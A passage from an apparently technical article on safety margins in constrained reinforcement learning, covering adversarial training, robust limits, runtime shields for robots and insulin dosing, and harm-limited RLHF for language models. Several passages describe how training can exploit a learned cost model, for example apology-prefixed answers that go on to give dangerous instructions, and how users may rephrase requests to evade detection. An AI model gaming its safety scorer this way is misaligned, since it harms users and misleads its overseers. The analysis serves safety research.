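| Ant-Circle | 187 → 122 | −35% | 67 → 1.9 | 9.0 |

Costs fell sharply on every task, but the policies lost between a tenth and more than half of their reward. They lost a larger share on every Circle task than on any Run task. The last column shows that the cost-maximising attack doesn't always find the most harmful errors, since it picks them with a learned critic. On Drone-Circle, the trained policy's cost was 0.9 under the attack it had trained against and 11.2 under the other.

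Random errors in training were a poor substitute. On Car-Run, a policy trained with random errors of the same size still had a cost of 184 under the cost-maximising attack. Harmful errors are too rare among random ones to affect the average, which is the weakness of training on a mixture.

The rewards on Car-Run fit the earlier explanation that the safest policies drive more slowly. The trained policy earned 506 without errors and 553 under the cost-maximising attack, close to the 561 that the ordinary policy earned without errors. The attack therefore probably pushes the car up to the speed threshold but not over it. If so, the trained policy's margin below the threshold matches the errors it trained with. Liu and colleagues used the same size of error in training and testing, so the results don't show what happens when errors are larger.

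They warn that adversarial training might be unstable on complex problems and could be expensive on real robots, because someone has to attack the agent while it collects data.

### The limit still binds in the worst environment

Robust training usually still leaves a policy with no margin in its worst environment. The coin argument for ordinary CMDPs also applies here, because a coin toss between two policies averages their costs and rewards in every environment. The mixture's worst-case cost is therefore at most the weighted average of their worst-case costs, and its worst-case reward is at least the weighted average of their worst-case rewards. So if a robust policy's worst-case cost is below the limit, and some other policy has a higher worst-case reward, putting a small weight on the other policy gives a mixture that has a higher worst-case reward than the robust policy and still keeps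 the limit.

The argument holds exactly for agents that are allowed to toss such a coin. An ordinary policy can stop short of the limit because it may not be able to reproduce the mixture in every environment.

The robust warehouse policy causes exactly 0.05 collisions per trip on the wet floor. If oil makes the floor more slippery still, and the fast route causes 0.16 collisions, the robot causes

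0.25 × 0.16 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.055

and breaks the limit. It does so by less than the ordinary optimum, which would cause 0.0725. The designer could add the oily floor to the uncertainty set, which would cut fast trips to 21.4% and the reward to 6.86. The new policy would then be at its limit on the oily floor, and a fast route with 0.18 collisions would take it to 0.054.

Sampling many environments makes such surprises less likely. If the designer draws 99 floors at random and requires the policy to keep the limit on each, Campi and Garatti's theorem applies, because the robot has one decision variable and its cost on each floor is linear in that variable. On average, the chance that the policy breaks the limit on a new floor is then at most 1%. This bound does not cover oil, though, if none of the sampled warehouses could have had any.

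A designer can also tighten the limit within the robust problem. With a limit of 0.045 on the wet floor, the robot takes the fast route on 20.8% of trips and earns 6.83. It causes 0.049 collisions per trip on the oily floor, even though that floor was never in the uncertainty set.

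## Can margin be restored while the policy is in use?

The methods described so far set a policy's caution before anyone uses it, so they can't respond to a change the designer didn't foresee, such as the oily floor. A shield checks the policy's actions during use and blocks or changes those it predicts to be unsafe, without changing the policy itself.

Suppose a shield lets the warehouse robot accelerate only if it predicts that the robot could still stop with 20 centimetres to spare. A wet floor lengthens the braking distance by 40 centimetres. If the shield's forecast still assumes a dry floor, the robot can hit someone. If the shield has updated its forecast from the last few stops and is wrong by only 10 centimetres, the margin is enough, because it has to cover only the forecast's error rather than the full 40 centimetres. But that error may also grow when the floor changes.

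### A shield for patients with diabetes

Kwon and colleagues built a shield for the insulin policies that became less safe on new patients. Each policy assigns a probability to every combination of insulin dose and meal size, from a short list of levels. Every five minutes the shield adjusts these probabilities:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it favours a rescue meal and penalises all insulin.
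2. If glucose is between 70 and 180, it penalises all but the two lowest dose levels.
3. If glucose is at least 80, it takes the doses that the policy considers most likely and pairs each with every meal size. A neural network forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair.
4. It penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 at some point, or rises above an upper threshold set below 180.

The clinical limit for low glucose is 70, so the threshold of 80 is a state margin of 10 mg/dL.

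A penalty makes an action less likely without forbidding it. The weakest penalty divides an action's odds by about 150, so a policy that would have chosen a risky dose 90% of the time still chooses it about 6% of the time. The strongest penalty makes that probability negligible. Kwon and colleagues used validation data to choose the penalty's strength for each algorithm.

They also switch off the forecast check between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there made the shield recommend rescue food too often. In that range the patient depends mainly on the original policy, even though the range includes the whole safety margin.

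### The guarantee

The guarantee rests on how far the forecast can be wrong. Suppose that, for any action, the probability that the forecast overestimates glucose by more than ε at any time in the forecast period is at most α. If the shield permits an action only when the forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, then with probability at least 1 − α

actual glucose ≥ forecast − ε ≥ 70

throughout the period. A threshold of 80 corresponds to ε = 10.

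This holds for one action chosen in advance, but the shield compares several, so the optimiser's curse applies. Suppose ten candidate actions would all take the patient below 70, and each forecast has a 5% chance of being too high by more than ε. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one action passes can be as high as 40%, though forecasts for the same patient probably share much of their error.

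The guarantee also covers only the actions that the shield checks. If the shield penalises every dose it has checked, the policy becomes more likely to choose an unchecked one.

### Gains and failures

The table shows the time in range of shielded policies on new patients, with the change due to the shield in brackets, in percentage points.

| Algorithm | Type 1, pump | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
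|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 85.6% (+8.1) | 93.0% (+14.2) | 81.8% (+4.5) |
| CPO | 85.5% (+4.7) | 95.1% (+13.5) | 80.0% (+5.2) |
| CRPO | 83.8% (+7.8) | 86.5% (+8.0) | 85.6% (+11.8) |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.7% (+5.8) | 81.4% (+4.1) | 73.4% (+0.7) |
| CUP | 73.3% (−0.2) | 80.2% (+4.2) | 84.5% (+3.7) |
| PCPO | 35.1% (−0.1) | 43.6% (+2.0) | 45.1% (+2.9) |

With the shield, PPO-Lag met both clinical targets in all three conditions. The size of its gain in time in range is less certain. Averaged over the three conditions, the gain was 8.9 points according to the table's figures, but 5.6 points in the test of patients' compliance when patients accepted every recommendation.

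PCPO gained little because the shield only reweights a policy's candidate actions, and PCPO's were poor. Kwon and colleagues also describe CUP as a poorly performing controller, but without a shield it had the highest time in range of all eight algorithms on new patients, so a weak policy can't fully explain CUP's small gains.

For patients without pumps, the shield made glucose more variable under three algorithms. Under TRPO-Lag, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean rose by 5.5 points, while time in range rose by only 0.7 points. Kwon and colleagues attribute such increases in variability to rescue meals, which raise glucose abruptly, and consider the trade-off worthwhile. That is reasonable for PPO-Lag, whose low-glucose events fell from 17.4% to 9.4%, but harder to defend for TRPO-Lag, given its small gain in time in range.

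A simpler shield with fixed rules shows why a forecast is useful. One of its rules blocks insulin whenever glucose is below 100 and falling. Among type 1 patients, this shield cut PPO-Lag's low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5%, but the larger margin against low glucose raised high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2% and reduced time in range. With the forecasting shield, each kind of event occurred about 4% of the time or less.

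### How wrong are the forecasts?

Kwon and colleagues set the margin at about twice the forecaster's typical error. In their main test, that error was 4.4 mg/dL as a root mean square, or 2.8 as a mean absolute error. But on separate, unseen test data, they report mean absolute errors from 8.1 (adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump) to 30.0 (children with type 1). The error was above 10 in five of the nine patient groups. Unless nearly all the errors in those five groups were underestimates, the guarantee's condition fails there for ε = 10 and any small α.

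The forecaster is meant to adapt to each patient by combining several learned basic glucose curves, using weights fitted to the patient's recent history. Fitting the weights to each patient helped only slightly. For children with type 1 diabetes, the error was 30.0 with personal weights and 31.1 with average weights for that type of diabetes.

The shield nevertheless raised time in range for most algorithms in type 1 diabetes, where the forecasts were worst. Even a very inaccurate forecast can show which of two doses is worse. The rescue rule and the dose cap, which don't use forecasts, may also account for some of the gain. The results are stronger evidence that the shield helps in practice than that its guarantee holds.

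### A margin that follows the forecast error

A fixed margin of 10 can't respond when forecasts get worse. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) let the margin grow with recent forecast errors. Their robots perform Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the agent can't observe gravity, friction, mass, inertia or damping, all of which vary between episodes.

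When a robot comes close to a danger, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each. It subtracts the current error bound twice from each predicted distance to the danger, once for the robot's position and once for its surroundings. It then chooses at random among the best actions with a positive result. If no result is positive, it takes the action with the highest result.

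The error bound comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the next one. In the simplest version, with a failure rate of 2% and 99 recorded errors, the bound is the 98th smallest. If the robot then drives onto ice and every new error is larger than all the old ones, it takes two new errors to raise the bound to their level. With 999 recorded errors, it takes 20. A long period of good forecasts slows the response to a change. The adaptive version used here adjusts the bound as conditions change, but only after errors have occurred.

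If δ is the permitted failure rate of the predictions, the theorem bounds the share of steps with a violation by

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where ε̄ is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for situations where the shield has no safe action to choose. With δ = 2% and ε̄ = 0, a 1,000-step episode has an expected cost of at most 20, just inside the usual limit of 25. If ε̄ is 1%, the bound is 29.8. The theorem doesn't give the value of ε̄, so a designer can't tell in advance which case applies.

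Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues trained policies with hidden parameters drawn from 0.3 to 1.7, then tested them with more obstacles and with parameters outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. They report that combining the shield with a training term that steers the policy away from unsafe actions gave a consistently good balance of reward and violations. The algorithms they compared it with did worse, even though they received the true parameters as inputs. The shield alone also worked well but less consistently, so it doesn't replace cautious training.

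The full check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run. According to the paper, the filter may fail if the predictor's training data cover extreme dynamics poorly. The error bound can grow in that case, but a larger bound doesn't help if the robot has no safe action left.

### Dividing the remaining limit between steps

Shields can also keep track of the cost budget. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns the remaining budget into a threshold for each step:

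threshold = g × remaining budget / remaining steps

The factor g is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or its density changes quickly. If an action's estimated cost is above the threshold, the Constraint Projection Safety Shield replaces it with a safer one. If the cost estimate is accurate and a safe enough action always exists, the total cost can't exceed the limit, because no step adds more than its share of what remains of the limit.

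Unused budget makes the shield looser. A step that costs no more than its share leaves at least as much for each later step, so while the shield works, only g can make it stricter, although Tomashevskiy describes it as becoming stricter as the budget runs down. With g at 1 and a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps, the threshold starts at 0.025 and rises to 0.25 after 900 steps without any cost. If every contact cost 1, as in Safety Gym, the rule would forbid all contact until about 25 steps remained and then allow it at every step. The driving experiments use a graded cost based on closeness to danger, which makes the change more gradual, but the agent can still use any margin it has built up.

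The experiments used four simulated driving tasks and a policy trained with DQN, a standard algorithm without a cost limit. The shield cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. Averaging the four tasks separately for each level of change in the traffic gives a less favourable picture:

| Change in traffic | Collision rate, no shield | Collision rate, shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.0015 |
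| Mild | 0.074 | 0.0035 |
| Average | 0.098 | 0.0126 |
| High | 0.082 | 0.0100 |

With the shield, the collision rate is about seven times as high under a high level of change as under none, while the unshielded rate hardly changes. The shield still prevents most collisions, but it is less effective when conditions change. The exact ratio is unreliable because several of the reported standard deviations are larger than the rates. Some figures may also contain copying errors, because for merging traffic the collision rate and a separate measure of near misses are identical at two levels of change.

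The shield also reduced the minimum distance to other vehicles or road edges in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and level of change. Tomashevskiy takes this as a sign that the shield isn't needlessly cautious, but the shorter distance also means a smaller state margin. The experiments don't measure how much the shield reduces reward, or how it would work with a policy trained to stay within a limit.

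*ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) limits expected future cost instead of the cost of each step. Its shield divides a risk budget among the possible actions so that their average risk stays within the budget. A learned cost critic estimates how much of the budget each action needs. If no action fits, the shield takes the one with the lowest estimated cost.

In the warehouse, such a shield would permit as many fast trips as the ordinary optimum, so it would enforce the limit without adding margin. If the floor got wet and the critic learned the fast route's new collision rate, the shield would cut fast trips to 25%. If the critic still used the dry-floor rate, the robot would exceed the limit as before. ProSh's safety bounds include the critic's largest error, which a wet floor can increase.

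### Policies that accept a new limit

Some policies take the limit as an input, so a designer can lower it without retraining. CAPS, which switches between policies trained on recorded data, applies the limit only when it chooses an action, so changing the limit changes which actions it can choose.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for agents that adapt to a new task from their recent experience, without changing their network's weights. The method makes a candidate action less likely if its predicted future cost exceeds the remaining budget.

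Both methods depend on cost critics, which may have been trained under the old conditions. If the warehouse robot's critic still predicts collisions for a dry floor when the floor is wet, someone has to lower the limit to 0.04, as in training. Lowering it only to 0.045 would leave the robot at 0.0575 collisions per trip. An adjustable limit saves the time and expense of retraining, but the designer still has to know how much the risk has risen.

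### Who notices the change?

Counting collisions is a slow way to detect that conditions have changed. Even an operator who knows the optimal robot's exact collision rate on a dry floor needs about 1,800 trips on a wet floor to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level. By then the robot has had about 27 more collisions than the limit allows.

Forecast errors can reveal the change much sooner, because every stop provides a measurement of braking distance. The adaptive shield uses its forecast errors this way. Tomashevskiy's shield instead monitors traffic density, which would not reveal a wet road with the usual number of cars on it.

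Even with a quick detector, the agent acts on old assumptions for a period after conditions change. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this period in simulated merging traffic. The traffic switches between patterns of behaviour, and the experiment records each switch so that researchers can count the violations that follow it. The paper's shield predicts costs using its own estimate of the current pattern, so a late or mistaken estimate makes its predictions wrong.

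Some changes can't be detected until it is too late to respond. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress can invalidate their glucose forecasts, because nothing in the patient's recent history predicts either one. A cautious policy can also hide a change. If the warehouse robot always drives slowly on a wet floor, its braking forecasts may stay accurate at that speed, but it never measures how far it would slide at full speed.

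## Does the same problem arise in language models trained under a harm limit?

A language model is also a policy, where the state is the prompt plus the text written so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this description to treat safe text generation as a CMDP. In the methods below, an episode is one answer, and the model receives one reward and one cost when the answer is complete.

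### How Safe RLHF limits harm

Developers commonly refine language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training then adjusts the language model to raise the predicted reward. If the reward model gives only one score, that score has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when a user asks for something dangerous.

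Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated them. Annotators ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each answer safe or harmful, using 14 categories such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. The reward model R learned from the helpfulness rankings, using the formula

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = σ(R(A) − R(B))

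where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The cost model C learned which answer is more harmful in the same way. Rankings alone can't show where harm begins, because adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the cost model on the safety labels, with σ(C) as the predicted probability of a "harmful" label. A cost of 0 then means 50%, and a cost of −3 means about 5%. Unlike a count of collisions, this cost can be negative.

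Ideally every answer would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues considered that too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average over prompts and answers:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

The multiplier follows a variant of the usual Lagrangian update,

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(E[C] − d)

If α = 0.04, λ = 1 and the average cost is 5 over the limit, one update raises λ by 22%. When the average cost is below the limit, λ shrinks but never reaches zero.

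Training also penalises the model in proportion to the KL divergence between its answers and those of a reference model. The mixing argument still holds, because a mixture of two models diverges from the reference by no more than the weighted average of their divergences. So if the best model trained without the harm limit would exceed it, the best model under the limit again has zero margin below it.

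### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that follows instructions but often answers harmfully. In each of three rounds, they collected and labelled new answers, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that had produced harmful answers. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two, so the later rounds used a tightened limit if 0 is the real boundary.

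Annotators labeled 53.08% of the starting model's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also preferred the final model for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the starting model was far from the best available trade-off between the two.

The evaluation prompts covered the same 14 categories and included a tenth of the attack prompts from each round. The 2.45% figure therefore mostly reflects kinds of prompt the designers had anticipated.

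Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties on harm, from 0.01 to 100, and none matched the adjustable multiplier. A finer search might have found a better fixed value, but a designer would have to repeat the search for every new model.

### Safe answers can offset harmful ones

A limit on average harm across prompts can still allow harmful answers. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average, −2.5, meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful.

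A language model can meet the harm limit even if most of its answers are harmful. If 90% of answers have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of −9, the average is exactly 0. Collision counts can't cancel out this way, because no trip has a negative number of collisions.

The average also depends on which prompts people send. In Peng and colleagues' example, the average rises above 0 once more than two-thirds of users send the second prompt. Someone who sends only that prompt gets a harmful answer every time, whatever the average.

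Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces C with max(C, 0), so that safe answers can no longer offset harmful ones. The new average is zero only if every answer is safe. During training, every answer contributes its reward to the objective, and harmful answers also incur a penalty. As with a robot whose cost limit is zero, the penalty can rise but never fall, so Peng and colleagues cap it.

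The experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. The table gives results on the test prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, scored by the cost model that both methods used in training. The cost limit was 0.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
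| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had a margin of 6.92 on average cost, yet 23% of its answers were harmful, so a positive margin on this kind of average is weak evidence of safety.

Neither Safe RLHF model ended at the limit. One likely reason in the Llama run is that Peng and colleagues kept λ between 1 and 80, so the penalty on cost continued after the model had met its limit. These runs therefore don't show where a Lagrangian method would settle without bounds on λ.

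Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the rectified cost alone. But in the Llama runs they also gave RePO a learning rate two and a half times as high, which may explain part of its advantage.

RePO doesn't distinguish between an answer with a cost of −0.1 and one with a cost of −10. Where helpfulness and safety conflict, the answer with the highest reward could be just inside the boundary, the equivalent of a small state margin. The low average costs suggest that many answers were well inside it, though a group of them could still have had costs close to 0.

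*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends limits on average harm, arguing that a limit on every answer makes training brittle and dominated by the worst violation. This objection applies less to RePO, which penalises the average excess over the limit rather than the largest.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. Its method, RAD, aims for a model whose cost is no higher at any percentile, so that its worst 1% of answers are no worse than the reference model's worst 1%. In practice, RAD adds up the improvements across percentiles, counting those where the new model is worse as zero, and requires the total to reach a set amount. A model could therefore meet the requirement if its safest answers became much safer, even if its worst answers got worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge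 that their measure doesn't certify an improvement at every percentile. A designer can reduce the problem by giving the highest-cost percentiles more weight.

### The cost is a learned score

In Safety Gym, the software detects every contact with an obstacle. Nothing comparable detects harm in text, so the limit applies to the cost model's predictions. In the three rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of test answers as safe or harmful. Accuracy may have fallen after the first round because the prompts and answers were harder, but Dai and colleagues don't isolate the cause.

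Training favours answers with low predicted costs, so the optimiser's curse applies here too. Suppose that in the cost model's training data, most answers that begin with an apology are safe refusals. The cost model may then predict a low cost for any answer that begins with an apology, including one that goes on to give dangerous instructions. If such answers also earn high rewards, training the language model will make them more common, even though the cost model's data contained few of them.

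The penalty for moving away from the reference model limits this drift. Dai and colleagues also retrained the cost model on new answers in each round. The final 2.45% comes from human labels, so errors in the cost model can't have produced it directly.

Many later experiments reuse the cost models that Dai and colleagues released, or others trained on the same data. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent example. If researchers use the same cost model for training and testing, the cost model's mistakes make the language model less safe without lowering its test score.

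Peng and colleagues therefore also used GPT-4o, a separate language model, to rate answers to 100 of the familiar test prompts. It rated 81% of the Safe RLHF model's answers safe, while the cost model rated 90.6% safe on the full set. For RePO, the figures were 94% and 96.1%. Both methods trained against the same cost model, so the larger gap for Safe RLHF isn't clear evidence that training exploited the cost model's errors.

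### A margin for sampling error

To guard against sampling error, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, tighten the limit during training and then test the result. Their method, HC-RLHF, first divides the prompts into two sets. On the first set, it trains the model under the constraint

mean cost + K × standard deviation ≤ d

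The value of K depends on the batch size B and the number n of prompts kept for the test:

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

For 90% confidence, t is about 1.3. With batches of 64 answers and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.69. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, the average cost in training must be about 6.9 below the limit.

The second set is for the test. HC-RLHF accepts the model only if

mean cost + t × standard deviation / √n ≤ d

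With the same numbers, this requires a margin of only 0.2, so a model that meets the training constraint should usually pass. If it fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the original model. Because training never used the test prompts, the probability of accepting a model whose average cost is over the limit is at most 10%, provided the sample mean is approximately normally distributed.

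In 30 trials with a small model and a limit of 0, every model passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would be about a 4% chance of 30 successes in a row. The result supports the guarantee, but the limit may have been easy to meet. In a separate experiment with one run per setting, both Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

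HC-RLHF's extra caution did not appear to make its answers less helpful. In GPT-4's comparisons of answers to 100 new prompts, HC-RLHF beat Safe RLHF by 46% to 29% on harmlessness and by 55% to 30% on helpfulness. A stricter limit can't increase the highest possible reward, so the Safe RLHF model had probably not reached the highest reward its own limit allowed.

The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, so individual answers can still be harmful. Chittepu and colleagues also treat answers that score above 0 as harmful, but they trained their cost model on rankings alone, which don't determine where the boundary between safe and harmful lies. Dai and colleagues used safety labels to fix that boundary at 0.

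The guarantee also does not cover changes in the prompts. Chittepu and colleagues say it assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and in use. They warn that harmful requests may become more common or users may rephrase them to evade detection.

### What happens on new kinds of prompts?

When a model gives single answers, changing the prompts changes only the starting situation. The dynamics stay the same because each new token is added to the text, so the possible rise in average cost is easy to bound. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) assumes that costs lie between −M and M. If new prompts replace a share ε of the old ones, the average cost can rise by at most 2εM. With M = 20 and 5% new prompts, the rise is at most 2, so a margin of 2 below the cost limit would be enough to stay within it.

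This bound assumes that the cost model is right about the new prompts. Peng and colleagues doubted this and used GPT-4o as the only judge on four more sets of prompts. PhysicalSafety contains misleading requests about everyday dangers, such as one to explain why holding soda in the mouth for an hour removes plaque. CoNa contains requests for hateful speech, Controversial covers divisive topics, and MaliciousInstructions contains openly harmful requests. The table shows the share of safe answers from Alpaca-7B before and after training. The last column shows the percentage fall in harmful answers under Safe RLHF, calculated from these figures.

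| Prompts | Before training | Safe RLHF | RePO | Fall in harmful answers, Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar test set | 48.0% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 63% |
| PhysicalSafety | 16.0% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 7% |
| CoNa | 19.8% | 42.7% | 66.7% | 29% |
| Controversial | 20.0% | 50.0% | 67.5% | 38% |
| MaliciousInstructions | 15.5% | 66.3% | 84.7% | 60% |

Both trained models were less safe on all four new sets than on the familiar one. The untrained model was too, so part of the drop comes from harder prompts. The last column partly adjusts for this. Safe RLHF worked almost as well on openly harmful requests as on familiar prompts, but it hardly helped with physical dangers, possibly because none of the 14 harm categories specifically covers accidental injury, although one includes misinformation about safety.

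RePO did better on every set, but about half of its answers on PhysicalSafety were still harmful. As in the Llama comparison, the two models also had different training set-ups, because the Safe RLHF model was the one Dai and colleagues released. Chittepu and colleagues likewise report that RAD was more harmless than Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside its training data, and remained competitive in helpfulness.

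These tests show that safety can fall when prompts change, but they don't show that a thin cost margin is the reason. The Safe RLHF model's average cost was 12.5 below its limit on familiar prompts, and Peng and colleagues didn't measure its cost on the new ones. Without an experiment that varies only the training limit, we can only infer from the theory and from robot and medical tasks that a larger margin would protect language models.

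Designers might also adjust the balance between reward and cost after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's weights. As with the shields for robots, this correction can only be as good as the cost estimate it uses.

How far the evidence applies to commercial models depends on how developers train them, and published descriptions of that training can be ambiguous. In their paper on HC-RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues list Meta's Llama 2 among systems that combine two reward models heuristically, but also among those that use a safety model as a constraint. Dai and colleagues write that Llama 2's approach requires manually adjusting the weights on reward and cost. These descriptions do not show that Meta set an explicit limit on expected cost.

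The inference is less direct for agents that browse the web or run programs. Dai and colleagues designed Safe RLHF for single-turn conversations, where one harmful answer ends the episode. An agent's actions change what it sees next, and the websites and software it uses can change, so its dynamics can shift as a robot's do. The effects can build up over a long task.
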